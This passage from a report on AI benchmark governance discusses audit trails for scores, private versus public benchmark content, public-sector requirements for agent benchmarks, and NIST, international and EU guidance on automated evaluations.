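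Ganhotra's evidence shows that the problem is real. Besides the two SWE-bench withdrawals, it includes a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most similar to a model's training data and those least similar. The evidence that an audit trail would change anyone's behaviour is weaker. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have added warnings about memorisation to their scores but still publish them. A buyer who ignores a footnote may ignore an audit trail too, but people can quote the second score as easily as the first, so it could be the most useful part of the proposal.

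The rule would also apply to internal benchmarks, which developers increasingly quote when they release a model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test, and Cursor promoted Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench.

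A company could publish an audit trail for an internal benchmark without releasing the tasks. It could give the number of tasks, their origin, the reviewers' qualifications and the share of tasks they rejected. Outsiders would still have to trust the company, but they could hold it to specific claims. Leaderboard teams can't enforce the rule for these scores, which never pass through a leaderboard. Large customers could enforce it by refusing to consider internal scores that come without an audit trail.

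### Public design and private tasks

Publishing tasks also lets developers train on them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its content private. The design describes the ability the benchmark should measure and gives evidence that its scores measure it. They use "content" to mean the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method of combining results into a score.

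Keeping the content private protects the score against memorisation. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. They also draw on economic models of people who adapt to how they are judged. In most of these models, some secrecy or randomness reduces gaming because people can't see the exact rule and tailor their work to it. The results depend on the assumptions, and openness can work better when people respond to a known test by getting better at the job.

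Publishing a benchmark's design protects readers from a misleading label. If a company presents a set of recall questions as a test of general intelligence, outsiders who know what the test covers can object.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university entrance exam, keeps the current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST, the US standards institute, does something similar for face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images they have never seen and publishes the results.

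Hidden questions are harder to keep secret when testing a commercial AI model, because the evaluator has to send each one to the developer's servers, where the developer can store it. With an agent, the developer also receives every file the agent reads during a task, although the tests themselves can stay in a separate container. Truong and colleagues therefore want maintainers to keep replacing the hidden questions. That would add to maintenance costs, which benchmark teams already struggle to fund.

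The proposal would also prevent most of the outside audits that have found faults in agent benchmarks. Many of those faults were in what Truong and colleagues call "content". Outsiders can confirm the unfair test in SWE-bench Verified's pylint task, for example, only because the tests are public. If the tests were private, the benchmark could have an excellent published design and still reject correct answers.

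Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of the grading to keep private. They define the rule for matching answers as private content, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria and methods among the things to publish. Whether to publish the grading matters a lot for an agent benchmark, because so many of the errors are in the grader.

Some people prefer complete openness and would deal with contamination by constantly adding new tasks, which is close to what Terminal-Bench does. Others would keep almost everything secret because they care more about an uncontaminated score than about whether outsiders can reproduce it.

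When a benchmark's tasks are private, readers depend heavily on its owner's independence. Scale AI runs leaderboards with undisclosed tasks and also supplies training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this training data may resemble the test tasks, which would help its customers' models. Hidden questions don't prevent selective reporting either. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public ask questions and vote on models' answers, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the strongest.

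An independent reviewer could inspect the private tasks in confidence and publish the share that are faulty. The maintainers could also publish a random sample of tasks each year and replace them with new ones. Outsiders could then estimate the fault rate for the whole benchmark, although the published tasks could no longer be used for testing.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to report their purpose, methods, model settings and sources of error. It also tells them to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

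NIST is extending private testing to AI models. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme will grade models on data that only NIST holds, Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme will start with models that process both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). NIST has no product on the leaderboard, which removes one reason for distrust, but outsiders won't be able to check its answer key.

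### What a public agency would need from a benchmark

A government department may need to know things about an agent that a pass rate doesn't cover. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, a study from January, used research on public administration to work out what a suitable benchmark would include:

- Its tasks depend on one another, as the steps of an official procedure do.
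- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The tasks occur in public bodies or are subject to the same legal requirements.
- It reports what the agent costs to run.
- It reports fairness, for example whether the agent works equally well for different groups of people.

A benchmark also has to cover a whole procedure to count as realistic. Researchers who studied failures of automated decision-making, including those in the Dutch benefits system and in Michigan, often found that officials had concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it. A benchmark that tests only isolated decisions would miss problems in those steps.

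Rystrøm and colleagues collected about 1,300 papers by searching for "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent", and had an open language model check them against the five criteria. No benchmark met all five. Of the papers they analysed, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% fairness and 77.6% neither. Only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks combined linked tasks with work specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, climate finance and logistics.

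The researchers tested the model's labels by labelling 54 papers themselves, with two people reading each. For the linked tasks criterion, the model's agreement with people was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model marked 27.3% of the labelled papers as meeting that criterion, while people marked 8.8%.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that stricter labelling would only strengthen their conclusion. That is true for linked tasks and realism, but the model was already stricter than the human labellers on public-sector relevance. It accepted 15.2% of papers, compared with their 23.5%, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding probably still holds, because a benchmark must report both cost and fairness to meet every criterion, and hardly any do.

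Some of the criteria matter more for one purchase than another. SWE-bench reports no fairness measure and contains no government work, but a department could still learn something from it about an agent meant to repair its website. It could learn very little about an agent meant to assess benefit claims. Rystrøm and colleagues accept that general benchmarks can be informative, and advise officials to treat each unmet criterion as a limit on what they can learn from a score.

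A purchasing agency could make this voluntary advice a requirement by writing it into its contracts. According to a list of NIST announcements, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI during procurement. The agency buys for much of the US federal government. Under that agreement, officials could ask suppliers for cost and fairness results before buying.

### Official guidance on benchmark evaluations

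The main American document on the subject is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI, part of NIST, released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls the contents "preliminary best practices" and hopes for their "voluntary adoption", so the draft is not binding.

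NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Its three sections cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. None of them covers maintaining or auditing a shared benchmark, so the draft does not assign that work to anyone.

Some of the advice in NIST's AI 800-2 draft would still make outside audits easier. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST tells evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Readers need item-level results to compare two agents task by task. NIST also lists releasing transcripts as an "emerging practice". The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a precondition for assessing an agent's safety.

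They also ask for repeated runs and more attention to reliability, based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. They found that faulty tasks distort some measures even more than they distort accuracy. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks both mistaken and overconfident if the answer key is wrong. After they removed the known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

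In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance ask NIST to require evaluators to record whether a benchmark can detect discrimination. They also want NIST to put its own resources into public benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment.

The Alliance tested whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas based on their race. Staff who read the raw results found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The Alliance also warns that an evaluation can stop working when a company withdraws the model that judges the answers, and wants evaluators to plan for a replacement. These are good reasons for stricter practice, but NIST's guidance is voluntary, so Congress or a purchasing agency would have to make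 it a legal requirement.

NIST does not appear to have finished the document. Its centre's announcements in early December 2026 include no final version. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still referred readers to the draft. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

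The Network offers its document as best practice for outside evaluators. The Network advises them to inspect a benchmark's questions by hand where possible, record what the benchmark is claimed to measure, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a representative sample. The document's formal scope excludes agent evaluations, but the Network thinks many of the practices apply to them too.

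This advice makes each evaluator responsible for checking the benchmark it uses. If ten organisations follow it for the same benchmark, they will check the same tasks ten times, which is the duplication that Inspect Evals was meant to reduce. The Network doesn't ask them to pool their findings or report faults to the maintainers, but it could easily add that request.

The Network also mentions the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter sets three standards for model evaluations: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. This standard is demanding for agent benchmarks because little evidence links their scores to performance at work. As the Network describes them, the standards concern the quality of an evaluation and don't make anyone responsible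 for maintaining the benchmarks it uses.

NIST's report AI 800-3 describes better ways to calculate the uncertainty of benchmark scores, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, none of which tests agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft released in August 2026, helps organisations design assessments for their own needs. A buyer could learn more from such an assessment than from a public leaderboard, but outsiders would find it hard to compare different organisations' results.

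NIST has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The duties NIST lists on the centre's page include helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluating risks to national security, but not maintaining shared public benchmarks.

The closest thing to a maintenance duty is in the US government's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the plan tells the institute to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations". That could cover the centre's own version of Cybench, but it wouldn't oblige the centre to repair the public original.
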